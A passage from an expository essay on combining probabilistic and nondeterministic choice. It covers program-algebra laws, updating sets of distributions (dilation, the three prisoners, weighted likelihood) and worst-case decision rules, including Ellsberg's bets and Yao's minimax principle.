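4. Now rename b as a, and d as c. The coin is between {a} and {c}, so the law must return a fair coin between a and c. But no distribution in S can become a fair coin, because each makes one outcome certain.

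The first step is again the coin toss between two copies. The natural way to form S is to pick one outcome from each set and toss a coin between them, but after the first renaming S would then contain the unwanted a ⊕ b.

Zwart and Marsden mention a stronger 2018 result by Dahlqvist and Neves that no way of flattening the combined construction meets the basic requirements. *Don't Try This at Home* (2018) shows that the opposite conversion, from sets of distributions to distributions over sets, is also impossible. A language can still have both kinds of choice, but its designers have to change at least one of the two standard constructions, because these theorems show that the two can't simply be joined.

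### Which law to give up

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, trace the conflict to a few simple laws. One is that a coin toss and a nondeterministic choice can swap places if neither depends on the other:

(P ⊓ Q) ⊕ (R ⊓ S) = (P ⊕ R) ⊓ (Q ⊕ S).

If this held along with the other obvious laws, the two kinds of choice would be identical:

1. P ⊓ Q = (P ⊓ Q) ⊕ (P ⊓ Q), because a coin between copies changes nothing.
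2. This equals (P ⊓ Q) ⊕ (Q ⊓ P), because the order of the options doesn't matter.
3. Swapping the toss and the choice gives (P ⊕ Q) ⊓ (Q ⊕ P).
4. This equals (P ⊕ Q) ⊓ (P ⊕ Q), because a fair coin treats both sides alike.
5. A choice between two copies changes nothing either, which leaves P ⊕ Q.

A language that distinguishes the two kinds of choice must therefore weaken at least one of these laws. The swap law does not hold for sets closed under averages.

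With *indexed valuations*, Varacca and Winskel also give up the swap, along with the law that a coin toss between two copies of a program changes nothing. An indexed valuation can list the same outcome several times with separate weights. A coin toss between a and a becomes "a with weight 1/2, and a with weight 1/2", which differs from "a with weight 1". A coin toss between two copies of a ⊓ b is then a different program from a ⊓ b, and no averages are necessary. The drawback is that a toss whose result is never used still changes a program's meaning, so deleting it doesn't give an equal program.

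Ong, Ma and Kozen's *Probability and Angelic Nondeterminism with Multiset Semantics* (2024) keeps that law but replaces sets with *multisets*, in which an outcome can occur more than once. A nondeterministic choice creates a copy of the computation for each option instead of picking one, and the copies toss their coins independently.

A nondeterministic choice between two copies of a program can differ from a single copy. Suppose the program is a ⊕ b, which produces a or b with probability 1/2 each. Both copies run, and they produce two a's with probability 1/4, one of each with probability 1/2, and two b's with probability 1/4. At least one a therefore appears with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a single copy.

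*A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* gives a simple explanation. We can treat programs of this kind as polynomials, in which a nondeterministic choice is multiplication and a coin toss is a weighted sum. The example is then

(a/2 + b/2)² = a²/4 + ab/2 + b²/4.

A coin flip between two copies of a program P changes nothing because P/2 + P/2 = P, but a nondeterministic choice between them does because P² is usually different from P. The distributive law that holds is the usual one, multiplication over addition. The paper uses this algebra in an algorithm that decides whether two programs are equivalent. Ong and colleagues had already proved von Neumann's trick correct using only equations, and shown that their programs and a matching type of automaton are equally expressive. Every loop must contain at least one visible action, which prevents infinitely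 many copies from producing the same result.

This approach suits a search that explores every option or a database query that returns several answers. It doesn't fit a scheduler, which picks one process to move next rather than running a copy of the system for each possibility.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2025) give each nondeterministic choice a name. Choices with the same name must have the same result, even in different branches of a program. If both nondeterministic choices in the earlier program (1 ⊓ 3) ⊕ (2 ⊓ 3) are named n, the adversary must pick the left option in both branches or the right option in both. Picking left gives 1 or 2 with equal probability, and picking right always gives 3, as in (1 ⊕ 2) ⊓ 3. If the choices have different names, the adversary can make each one separately.

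Suppose a ticket pays 2 euros if the result is 1, nothing if it is 2, and 1 euro if it is 3. Its expected value is always 1 euro with one name, but can be anything from 0.50 to 1.50 euros with two. Closing each branch under averages and then combining them gives the wider range in both cases, because it discards the link between the choices. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their bounds are never wider than those from sets closed under averages, and are sometimes tighter.

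Names block the second step of the argument, so the two kinds of choice do not collapse into one. Swapping the options in P ⊓ Q now means also swapping the meanings of "left" and "right" for that name, which may occur elsewhere. All the other laws hold, but programs can differ even if they produce the same set of distributions. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that this is unavoidable, because treating any more programs as equal would break either the laws or the link to sets of distributions. Their language has only finitely many outcomes and no loops. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) has since implemented the idea in Haskell, which checks the names automatically. Its compiler handles both kinds of choice in the same way and separates them only when it calculates the final probabilities.

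| Law | Closed sets | Indexed valuations | Multisets | Named choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin between copies changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A choice between copies changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The order of a choice's options doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | After relabelling |
| An independent toss and choice can swap | No | No | No | Yes |
| A coin distributes over a choice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
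| A choice distributes over a coin | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Named choices keep the most laws, but the best model depends on the program. If a scheduler can see the result of a coin toss before it chooses, the toss and the choice can't be swapped, and a model that allowed the swap would include a law that doesn't hold. Closed sets suit this case because they drop that law. If the choice is a fixed but unknown input that several parts of a program use, closed sets give the adversary a freedom it doesn't have, and named choices remove it.

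## Sets of distributions and how they learn

A set of distributions can describe either what a program can do or what a person knows. For example, someone who has read the description of Vardi's two coins knows only that the probability of heads is 1/2 or 2/3. When new evidence arrives, the obvious way to update such a set is to update each distribution separately. This can make people less certain no matter what they observe, or leave their beliefs unchanged despite overwhelming evidence.

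### Three ways to represent uncertainty

Halpern describes a bag of 100 marbles, like those Daniel Ellsberg used to study betting. Thirty are red, and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a marble at random.

The simplest representation is the set of possible outcomes, {red, blue, yellow}. It doesn't include how likely each outcome is, so it would be the same if 98 of the marbles were red.

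A set of distributions preserves the probability of red. It contains one distribution for each possible number of blue marbles, such as the one that assigns 0.3 to red, 0.2 to blue and 0.5 to yellow. Red has probability 0.3 in every distribution, while blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7.

The third representation is a *distribution over sets*, which Arthur Dempster introduced in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed into a theory of evidence. It assigns weights, called masses, to sets of outcomes, and the masses add up to 1. Here {red} has mass 0.3 and {blue, yellow} has mass 0.7, and the 0.7 is not divided between blue and yellow. The *belief* in an event is the total mass of the sets contained in it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. Blue has belief 0 and plausibility 0.7, the same as its lower and upper probabilities.

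A distribution over sets suits a process in which a random draw selects a set and a nondeterministic choice, which has no probabilities attached, then selects an outcome from that set. In Vardi's example the nondeterministic choice comes first, so a set of distributions suits it.

Dempster proved that every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of distributions, as Halpern and Pucella recall in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*. The converse is false, as the following example shows. Suppose a spinner can stop at a, b, c or d, and either it is fair or it stops only at a or c, with probability 1/2 each. Then "a or b" and "b or c" each have lower probability 1/2, and b alone has lower probability 0. A belief function with these values would have to give "a, b or c" at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, but the lower probability of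 "a, b or c" is 3/4, because the spinner may be fair.

If masses could reproduce these figures, the sets inside {a, b} would have total mass 1/2, and so would the sets inside {b, c}. The only set inside both is {b}, which would have mass 0, so the belief in "a, b or c" would be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. But a fair spinner stops at d a quarter of the time, so the lower probability of "a, b or c" is only 3/4.

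*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* puts sets of distributions at the top of a hierarchy of models, many of which are special cases of them. But a bare set of distributions can't represent some of its members as more credible than others. In *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, Halpern (2013) gives the example of someone who thinks a coin is probably close to fair. A set with every bias from 1/3 to 2/3 treats 1/2 and 2/3 alike, yet excludes 0.67, which is only slightly above 2/3.

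### Different sets with the same bounds

Lower and upper probabilities conveniently summarize a set of distributions, but they lose information. Halpern shows this with two more bags of 100 marbles. In the first, at most 50 marbles are blue and at most 50 are yellow. The second has equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles.

In both bags, blue can have any probability from 0 to 1/2, and so can yellow, while red can have any probability from 0 to 1. The bounds for each pair of colours follow from the bounds for the third colour, since "blue or yellow", for example, means "not red". The two bags therefore have the same lower and upper probabilities for every event.

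Now suppose someone draws a marble and announces that it isn't red. The probability of blue is then exactly 1/2 for the second bag, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for the first, because that bag may contain blue marbles and no yellow ones, or the reverse. Someone who had recorded only the bounds couldn't tell which answer was right.

The same thing happens with the two programs that He and colleagues compared, (1 ⊕ 2) ⊓ 3 and (1 ⊓ 3) ⊕ (2 ⊓ 3). If 1 stands for blue, 2 for yellow and 3 for red, the first program produces the second bag's distributions and the second program produces the first bag's, apart from rounding to whole marbles. The programs behave differently, but every event has the same lower and upper probabilities under both.

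The two bags do differ in their expected values. A bet that wins 1 euro if the marble is blue and loses 1 euro if it is yellow has an expected value of exactly 0 for the second bag, but one that can be anywhere from −0.50 to 0.50 euros for the first.

This is an instance of a general theorem. A set of distributions is *closed* if it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members, and *convex* if it contains all weighted averages of its members. When there are finitely many outcomes, lower expectations correspond one to one with closed convex sets of distributions. We can recover the set from the lower expectations by taking every distribution under which each quantity's expected value is at least its lower expectation.

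We can draw the distributions over three colours as points in a triangle, with one colour at each corner. A bound on a probability cuts the triangle along a line parallel to one of its sides. The distributions for the second bag form a line from the red corner to the middle of the opposite side, so cuts parallel to the sides can't isolate them. A bound on an expected value can cut the triangle in any direction.

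By a theorem of Peter Huber, a person's minimum values for bets are the lower expectations of some set if they meet three conditions:

- Two bets together are worth at least the sum of their separate values.
- Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number, or adding a fixed amount to them, changes the value in the same way.
- Raising payoffs never lowers the value.

Someone can specify a set of distributions without mentioning any individual distribution. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that linear programming can calculate lower expectations efficiently.

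For a distribution over sets, the bounds on events are enough. We find the lower expectation by multiplying the worst payoff in each set by the set's mass and adding the results. With 30 red marbles, a bet that pays 2 euros on red, 1 on blue and nothing on yellow has a lower expectation of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.60 euros.

A set of distributions has the same lower expectations as its convex hull. For a single toss, a coin whose bias is either 1/3 or 2/3 has the same lower expectations as a coin whose bias could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

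### Conditioning every member

The standard way to update a set P after observing an event U is to condition every distribution in it, dropping those that gave U probability 0:

P | U = {μ(· | U) : μ in P and μ(U) > 0}.

There are strong arguments for updating a single distribution by conditioning. Bas van Fraassen showed that conditioning is the only rule that gives the observation probability 1 and whose result does not depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. For sets of distributions, *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grove and Halpern, 2009) shows that many rules meet both requirements. One of them, called constraining, keeps only the distributions that already gave the observation probability 1.

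Grove and Halpern needed seven requirements to single out conditioning for sets, and they consider this list less compelling than the shorter one for a single distribution. The seventh limits how much an observation can raise an event's probability. Only conditioning and constraining satisfy the other six. Conditioning every member is therefore a natural rule for sets, but it is less well justified than conditioning a single distribution.

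### The three prisoners

In the three prisoners puzzle, the jailer names to prisoner a one of the other two who will be executed. The jailer has a choice only if a is the one pardoned. Let α be the probability that he then names b.

| Pardoned | Jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | α/3 |
| a | c | (1 − α)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

If the jailer names b, the probability that a will live is

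(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α/(1 + α).

If the jailer names c, the probability that a will live is (1 − α)/(2 − α). Since nobody has given odds for the jailer's choice, the set contains a distribution for every α from 0 to 1, so both expressions range from 0 to 1/2. The probability that a will live was exactly 1/3 before the answer, and it widens to this range whichever name a hears.

This widening is called *dilation*. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed that it is a general phenomenon, and Peter Walley gave an extreme case. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second result may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always match or always differ. Before we see the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. Afterwards, it can be anything from 0 to 1, whether the first landed heads or tails.

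Halpern considers the prisoner's dilation arguably acceptable, because we can see where it comes from. We never knew the jailer's habits, but they made no difference to a's chances until the jailer answered. Now, if α is 0, hearing "b" means that a will certainly die, and if α is 1, it means that a has an even chance of surviving. The range widens because it now reflects our ignorance of α.

Critics find it absurd that someone can know before asking that either answer will lead them to a wider range of probabilities, and yet not adopt that range straight away. Seidenfeld also pointed out that people who prepare for the worst case may pay not to receive information. For someone with a single distribution, by contrast, free information never lowers the expected value of the best decision.

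Both sides are partly right, because the two lower bounds of 0 come from different jailers. A jailer with α = 0 makes a's chance 0 after "b" and 1/2 after "c", and a jailer with α = 1 does the reverse. For any single jailer, a's chances after the two answers average 1/3, weighted by how often he gives each answer. The range is therefore correct for each answer separately, but it is a mistake to plan as if a's chance could be 0 after both.

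Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that this problem disappears when the set is *rectangular*, meaning that it contains every combination of its members' distributions over the observations and their conditional distributions for each observation. Conditioning then leads to the same worst-case decisions as planning in advance. The prisoner's set isn't rectangular because it doesn't combine one jailer's behaviour after "b" with another's after "c".

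*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) characterises exactly which sets of distributions average back to the original set after updating. With any other set, a person who makes worst-case decisions after the observation is implicitly using beliefs from outside the original set. The paper therefore recommends making worst-case decisions after an observation only with sets that average back.

### Sixty-six heads in 99 tosses

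Halpern considers a failure to learn more serious than dilation. Suppose a coin has bias 1/3 or 2/3, where the bias is the probability of heads, and the tosses are independent once we fix the bias. The first 99 tosses give 66 heads and 33 tails. The probability of this sequence is (2/3)⁶⁶(1/3)³³ if the bias is 2/3, and (1/3)⁶⁶(2/3)³³ if it is 1/3. The ratio of the two is

2⁶⁶/2³³ = 2³³,

or about 8.6 billion. Yet conditioning both distributions leaves the probability of heads on the next toss at "1/3 or 2/3", exactly as before.

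Conditioning a distribution μ on an observation U divides by μ(U), which measures how well μ predicted U. The division removes this information, so a distribution that predicted U badly stays in the set on equal terms with one that predicted it well. Conditioning removes only the distributions that gave U probability 0. If a coin's probability of heads is either 0 or 1, one head shows that it is 1, but if it is either 0.005 or 0.995, conditioning on any number of heads leaves both values in the set.

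A Bayesian with a prior over the two biases has no such difficulty. If the biases are equally likely at first, a single head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 5/9. After the 99 tosses, the probability that the bias is 1/3 is about 1 in 8.6 billion.

The Bayesian's result depends on the prior. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate if the hypotheses predict different data, but otherwise it never fades. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Karl Popper in which one hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that all swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. If the observers never leave Raleigh, the relative odds of the two hypotheses stay the same however many white swans they see.

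A person who doesn't want to choose one prior can use a set of priors, but this restores learning only if the set excludes extreme ones. If the prior probability of bias 2/3 can be anything from 0 to 1, its probability after the 99 tosses can be too. If the prior probability is between 0.01 and 0.99, the probability of heads on the next toss is within one in 100 million of 2/3. *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) explains that when the set includes every prior, no finite sample can overcome a sufficiently extreme one.

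The failure to learn is a fault only if every toss uses the same coin. As with repeated inputs in Vardi's example, past results can't help predict future ones unless something stays fixed. If an adversary picks a coin with bias 1/3 or 2/3 before every toss, "1/3 or 2/3" is the right answer for toss 100.

### Discarding distributions that fit badly

The most direct fix is to remove distributions that predicted the observation poorly. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed keeping a distribution only if the probability it gave the observation was at least q times the highest probability given by any distribution in the set, where q is between 0 and 1.

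Suppose a coin's bias can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, and 12 of 20 tosses land heads. Ordinary conditioning leaves the range unchanged. An alternative is to keep only the biases that make these tosses at least q times as likely as the best-fitting bias, 0.6, does. With q = 0.1, the range becomes 0.36 to 0.67, and with q = 0.5 it becomes 0.47 to 0.67. A larger q narrows the range faster but is more likely to discard the true distribution, and the evidence doesn't determine which q to use.

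With q = 1, only the best-fitting distributions remain. This *maximum likelihood* rule can make the order of the evidence matter. If we apply it after every toss of the coin with bias 1/3 or 2/3, a head followed by a tail leaves only 2/3, because the first toss permanently eliminates 1/3, while a tail followed by a head leaves only 1/3. If we apply the rule only after seeing both results, both biases fit equally well and remain.

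Maximum likelihood also goes wrong in the three-prisoners puzzle. The jailer says "b" with probability (1 + α)/3, so α = 1 fits that answer best, and prisoner a's chance of survival rises to 1/2. If he says "c", α = 0 fits best, and the chance again rises to 1/2. The rule therefore raises prisoner a's chance whatever the jailer says, which is the mistake the puzzle illustrates.

Dempster's rule for updating a distribution over sets gives the same result. It removes from every set the outcomes that the observation rules out, drops any empty sets, and rescales the remaining masses. At the start, each prisoner's pardon has mass 1/3, and the mass for a covers both possible answers. After the answer "b", the masses for a and c remain, and each becomes 1/2. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that Dempster's rule and maximum likelihood agree under certain conditions.

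A bookmaker could exploit someone who follows either rule. That person considers 33 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro if a lives, but 50 cents fair after either answer. The bookmaker can buy the ticket before the answer and sell it back afterwards for a certain profit of 17 cents. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) cites work by Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng on how the choice of conditioning rule can lead to dilation or to a sure loss of this kind.

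| Rule | Chance that a lives, after "b" | Chance of heads on toss 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition every member | 0 to 1/2 | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| Discard with q = 0.6, then condition | 1/6 to 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Keep only the best fit | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 1/3 | Almost exactly 2/3 |
| Ignore the observation | 1/3 | 1/3 or 2/3 |

The uniform prior gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but only by assuming that the jailer does not favour either name. Among the other rules, those that let us learn the most from the coin tosses also make us read the most into the jailer's answer.

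### Weighting instead of discarding

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, keep all the distributions but attach a weight from 0 to 1 to each. After an observation U, they condition every distribution and update its weight:

new weight of μ = old weight of μ × μ(U) / (largest value of old weight × probability of U in the set).

The division gives the best distribution a weight of 1. If all the weights start at 1, the 66 heads leave bias 2/3 with weight 1 and bias 1/3 with weight 2⁻³³. After the jailer says "b", the distribution with α = 1 has weight 1 and the one with α = 0 has weight 1/2. So a's chance still ranges from 0 to 1/2, but the lower end has less weight.

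Halpern and Leung's main example is a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Depending on the height of the stairs, exactly one or exactly ten cupcakes are broken. A passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are fine. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. After conditioning, one distribution still assigns probability 1 to one broken cupcake, and the other still assigns probability 1 to ten. The weights reflect what the robot has learned, because the weight of the second distribution falls to about 0.39.

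Unlike maximum likelihood, this rule gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, because the weights multiply. The weights follow a rule similar to the one for probabilities, but they aren't probabilities. They don't have to add up to 1, so a person can give full weight to every bias from 1/3 to 2/3. People also don't use them to average the distributions into one when making decisions.

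*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) derives the same form of update in two ways, from axioms and from a principle that updating should conserve information, which makes the rule look less arbitrary. But the derivations leave open a learning rate, which controls how strongly the evidence counts. With a rate of 1/2, for instance, the weight of bias 1/3 after the 99 tosses would be the square root of 2⁻³³, or about 1 in 93,000. The evidence used to normalise the weights can't determine this rate.

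Halpern and Leung warn against using weights if each toss may involve a different coin.

Some researchers build a new set at each stage instead of updating the old one. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) compares the two approaches. Suppose the prior probability of bias 2/3 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with 0.5 as the central estimate. After one head, conditioning every prior gives a range from 0.57 to 0.75 and moves the central estimate to 0.67. A new set that extends 0.1 on either side of that estimate goes up to 0.77, which is higher than any of the original priors produces. If the margin stays at 0.1, the set won't shrink to a single value, however many tosses follow.

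### Reporting evidence without a posterior

The remaining difficulty with weights is interpreting them. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill avoid this by reporting only the strength of the evidence, as with Bob's coin, which was either fair or double-headed. They extend the idea to whole systems by treating each possible initial nondeterministic choice as a hypothesis and its probability space as that hypothesis's predictions.

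For the coin with 66 heads, an observer can report a likelihood ratio of 2³³ in favour of bias 2/3 and let others apply their own priors. Someone who initially gave that bias a one-in-a-million chance should become 99.99% confident of it, while a prior of one in ten billion should rise to 46%.

An agent obtains no evidence about an initial choice if each of its possible observations has the same probability under every option compatible with that observation. In Halpern and Tuttle's footnote, the action has probability 1/2 on either input, so someone who sees only the action learns nothing about the bit. Seeing heads in Vardi's example does give some evidence about the input, because heads is more likely on input 1. Halpern and O'Neill prove that obtaining no evidence is equivalent to a form of secrecy if the agent's own choice is independent of the others'. This lets them define the secrecy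 of an input without assigning probabilities to the inputs.

Martin and colleagues also avoid a prior, but they do more than report a likelihood ratio. Their method scores each hypothesis by the probability of getting data that fit it at least as badly as the actual data, if that hypothesis is true. Bias 1/3 would produce 66 or more heads in 99 tosses less than once in 70 billion attempts, so its score is tiny. Bias 2/3 fits best and scores 1. The true hypothesis, whichever it is, scores 5% or lower at most 5% of the time.

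The score of "A or B" is the larger of the two scores, not their sum, so these scores aren't probabilities either. But *Possibilistic inferential models* shows that they determine a nonempty set of distributions, because the best hypothesis always scores 1, and that prices based on them therefore can't lead to a sure loss. The method thus starts without a prior and ends with an informative set, which conditioning on the set of all priors can't do. However, its guarantee is only about how often the method misleads people over many uses, and a person with good prior information may want more.

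### Ignoring the observation

Sometimes the best response to an observation is to ignore it. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which. Suppose one patient in three has tuberculosis and the doctor wants to make as few wrong diagnoses as possible.

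A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong with probability 1/3. If the doctor conditions every distribution on the address, the probability of tuberculosis dilates from 1/3 to the range from 0 to 1, whatever the address is. To guard against the worst case, the doctor would then have to choose between the two diagnoses by tossing a fair coin, and would be wrong half the time.

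Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address gives the best worst-case result if the set allows every possible link between address and disease. Ignoring the address leads to the same expected loss under every distribution in the set, because the frequency of each disease is the same in all of them. The set also includes the case where address and disease are independent. The address is useless in that case, so no plan can do better than the best diagnosis without it.

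The doctor can also avoid the coin toss by remembering more than a set of distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses sets in which each member pairs a measure with a number called an offset. The offset can store the loss that the doctor's plan risked at the addresses that didn't come up. When the doctor includes this loss, diagnosing flu still has a worst-case error of 1/3, while switching to a coin toss at one of two addresses raises it to 2/3.

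Ignoring information can even do better than a Bayesian who chooses a prior for convenience. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, two outcomes are equally likely and the observation is in fact irrelevant. Wrongly predicting the first outcome gives a loss of 1, and wrongly predicting the second gives a loss of 1.4. Always predicting the first gives an average loss of 0.5. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the possible links between observation and outcome, and has seen four earlier cases, predicts the second about 35% of the time and has an average loss of about 0.57. But if the observation fully determines the outcome, the Bayesian predicts correctly, while someone who ignores the observation is wrong half the time.

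Ignoring the observation is also a mistake if the stakes depend on it. Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a signal may be related to it in any way. A wrong prediction of the bit incurs a loss of 2 if the signal differs from the bit and 1 if it matches. Always predicting 0 can give an expected loss as high as 1. Predicting the signal's value with probability 1/3 and the opposite value otherwise gives an expected loss of exactly 2/3, however the signal and the bit are related. Grünwald and Halpern connect this to Halpern and Tuttle's betting game, since an opponent must know the signal to make the stakes depend on it.

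A person can also condition on part of an observation rather than all or none of it. If the doctor has statistics for each city but not for each neighbourhood, she can reasonably use the city and ignore the rest of the address. Grünwald and Halpern show that for any convex set of probabilities, some grouping of the observations gives reliable forecasts that no other reliable rule can uniformly narrow. The right grouping depends on the set. It doesn't always lead to the best worst-case decision, and in a version of the Monty Hall game no grouping does.

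## Acting on the worst case: what it gains and costs

The pragmatic claim was that a modeller who wants to prove a system correct loses nothing by leaving out probabilities that nobody has supplied. The equivalence proof supports this for guarantees, but people also use models to choose between options. A set of distributions may give each option a range of expected values, so we need a rule for comparing the ranges before we can choose. The best-known rule is to pick the option whose lower expectation, the bottom of its range, is highest.

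### Ellsberg's bets

Many people's choices fit this rule in a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Halpern retells it with the bag of 30 red marbles and 70 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. One marble will be drawn, and most people would rather win $1 if it is red than win $1 if it is blue. Most would also rather win $1 if it is blue or yellow than win $1 if it is red or yellow.

No single distribution fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than blue. The second requires P(blue) + P(yellow) to exceed P(red) + P(yellow), so blue must be more probable than red. The two preferences also violate Savage's condition that a preference between two acts doesn't depend on states in which both acts have the same result. Yellow is such a state, because both bets lose on yellow in the first choice and both win in the second.

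Lower expectations fit both preferences:

| Winning colours | Expected winnings | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Blue | $0 to $0.70 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $0.30 to $1 | $0.30 |
| Blue or yellow | $0.70 | $0.70 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler found conditions on preferences that lead to this rule, much as Savage's conditions lead to maximising expected utility. Halpern considers it debatable whether the new conditions describe rationality any better than Savage's, but he thinks they weaken the claim that Savage's conditions describe it.

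The experiments describe people's choices without showing that those choices are good. Someone who wants the highest guaranteed chance of winning can do better than betting on red by tossing a fair coin and betting on blue after heads and yellow after tails. If the probability of blue is b, this wins with probability b/2 + (0.7 − b)/2 = 0.35, whatever b is, compared with 0.3 for red. So the rule favours red only for people who can't or won't randomise. Tossing the coin helps only if nobody can change the contents of the bag after seeing how the coin landed.

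### Rules that disagree

In *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, Steven LaValle gives an example that distinguishes between the main decision rules. A friend offers you either 1 euro in cash or a 1,000-euro cheque that may bounce.

| Option | Cheque clears | Cheque bounces | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| Cheque | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose you have no odds for the cheque clearing, so your set contains every distribution over the two outcomes.

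The *best worst case* rule, also called maxmin, compares lower expectations. These are 1 euro for the cash and 0 for the cheque, so you take the cash.

Under the *least regret* rule, you choose the option whose largest expected regret across the set is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is how much worse its result is than the best one available in that state. Here you take the cheque, because you could miss out on 999 euros by taking the cash but only 1 euro by taking the cheque.

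*Dominance under every distribution* ranks one option above another only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The cheque has the higher expected value if it clears with probability above 1/1,000, and the cash does if the probability is lower, so this rule doesn't rank them.

Halpern also describes an optimistic rule, which compares acts by their upper expectations. A stricter version of dominance requires one act's lowest expected value to be at least as high as the other's highest, which he finds too conservative. Suppose one act has expected values of 2 and 4 under two distributions, and another has 1 and 3 respectively. The first is better under both, but the strict rule can't rank them because 2 is less than 3.

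Dominance under every distribution is the easiest of these rules to defend, since a person with any distribution in the set would agree with its verdicts, but it often gives none. Least regret always gives a ranking, but the ranking can depend on which options are available, as Halpern points out. Suppose the cheque is for only 3 euros. The largest regret is 2 for the cash and 1 for the cheque, so you take the cheque. Now someone also offers you a ticket that pays 2.50 euros if the cheque bounces. The largest regrets become 2 for the cash, 2.50 for the cheque and 3 for the ticket, so you switch to the cash because of a ticket you don't take. The best worst case rule avoids this problem because it evaluates each option separately.

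### Guarantees for parts of a system

The main advantage of worst-case reasoning is that its guarantees hold in every environment the model allows, including one that responds to what the system does. This matters most for components. Someone who writes a shared counter doesn't know which programs will use it. A proof that the counter is fast under one distribution of requests may not apply when another programmer builds it into a larger program.

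Bender, Blelloch and colleagues study components of this kind in *Fast Concurrent Primitives Despite Contention* (2026). When many processes write to the same memory location, the hardware handles the writes one at a time, so 1,000 simultaneous writes take 1,000 turns. Bender and colleagues construct replacements for basic memory operations that avoid these queues. With P processes, each operation takes time at most proportional to log P, with high probability.

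In their model, an adversary chooses which operation to request next, and on which process, after seeing the results and timing of all earlier operations. They explain that the adversary must be this strong because the timing of one response can determine what the surrounding program does next. Assuming such an adversary lets programmers combine the components without analysing them again. If a deterministic algorithm needs at most T instructions per operation in a model without queues, then a version that uses the new components takes time proportional to at most T log P, with high probability.

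### Yao's minimax principle

Andrew Yao showed in 1977 that a computer scientist who designs for the worst input faces the same limit as one who assumes a distribution over inputs, if that distribution is the hardest one.

Suppose a coin is under one of three cups, and you lift cups one at a time until you find it. If you use a fixed order, the coin may be under the last cup, so you may need three lifts. If you pick the order at random, the expected number of lifts is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 wherever the coin is. If the coin is instead equally likely to be under each cup, any fixed order that doesn't repeat a cup also has an expected number of 2, and no method does better.

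For a finite number of inputs and deterministic algorithms, Yao's principle is

min over R of max over x of C(R, x) = max over p of min over D of C(D, p).

On the left, R is a randomised algorithm, x is an input, and C(R, x) is the expected cost of R on x. On the right, p is a distribution over inputs, D is a deterministic algorithm, and C(D, p) is the average cost of D under p. Both sides equal 2 for the cups.

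The left side is at least as large as the right because an algorithm's cost on its worst input is at least its average cost under any distribution p. That average is in turn at least the best deterministic algorithm's average cost under p, since a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. The proof that the two sides are equal uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

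The equivalence proof for Halpern and Tuttle's argument concerned a finished system, while Yao's principle also covers the choice of algorithm. Researchers use the principle to prove that a problem is hard by picking a convenient distribution and showing that every deterministic algorithm performs poorly on average under it. No randomised algorithm can then guarantee better performance, even if nobody believes real inputs follow that distribution.

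The hardest distribution gives the right bound, but it doesn't always identify the right algorithm. If you believe the coin is equally likely to be under each cup, you have no reason to prefer a random order to a fixed one. But only the random order protects you if someone who knows your method hides the coin.

LaValle similarly observes that we can work backwards from virtually any worst-case decision to a prior that supports it. For example, taking the cash maximises expected winnings if the cheque bounces with probability 0.999999. LaValle then asks what justifies that particular prior. The question doesn't affect Yao's bounds, which are true whatever anyone believes. But it is a good objection to taking the cash, because few people think that a friend's cheque is more than 99.9% likely to bounce.

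### The costs of caution

Worst-case planners ignore how likely each outcome is, even when they have useful evidence. In LaValle's example, they take the cash even if they know the friend is wealthy and careful with money. A planner who gets the same offer from 100 friends still takes the cash each time, collecting 100 euros, although a single good cheque would be worth ten times that total.

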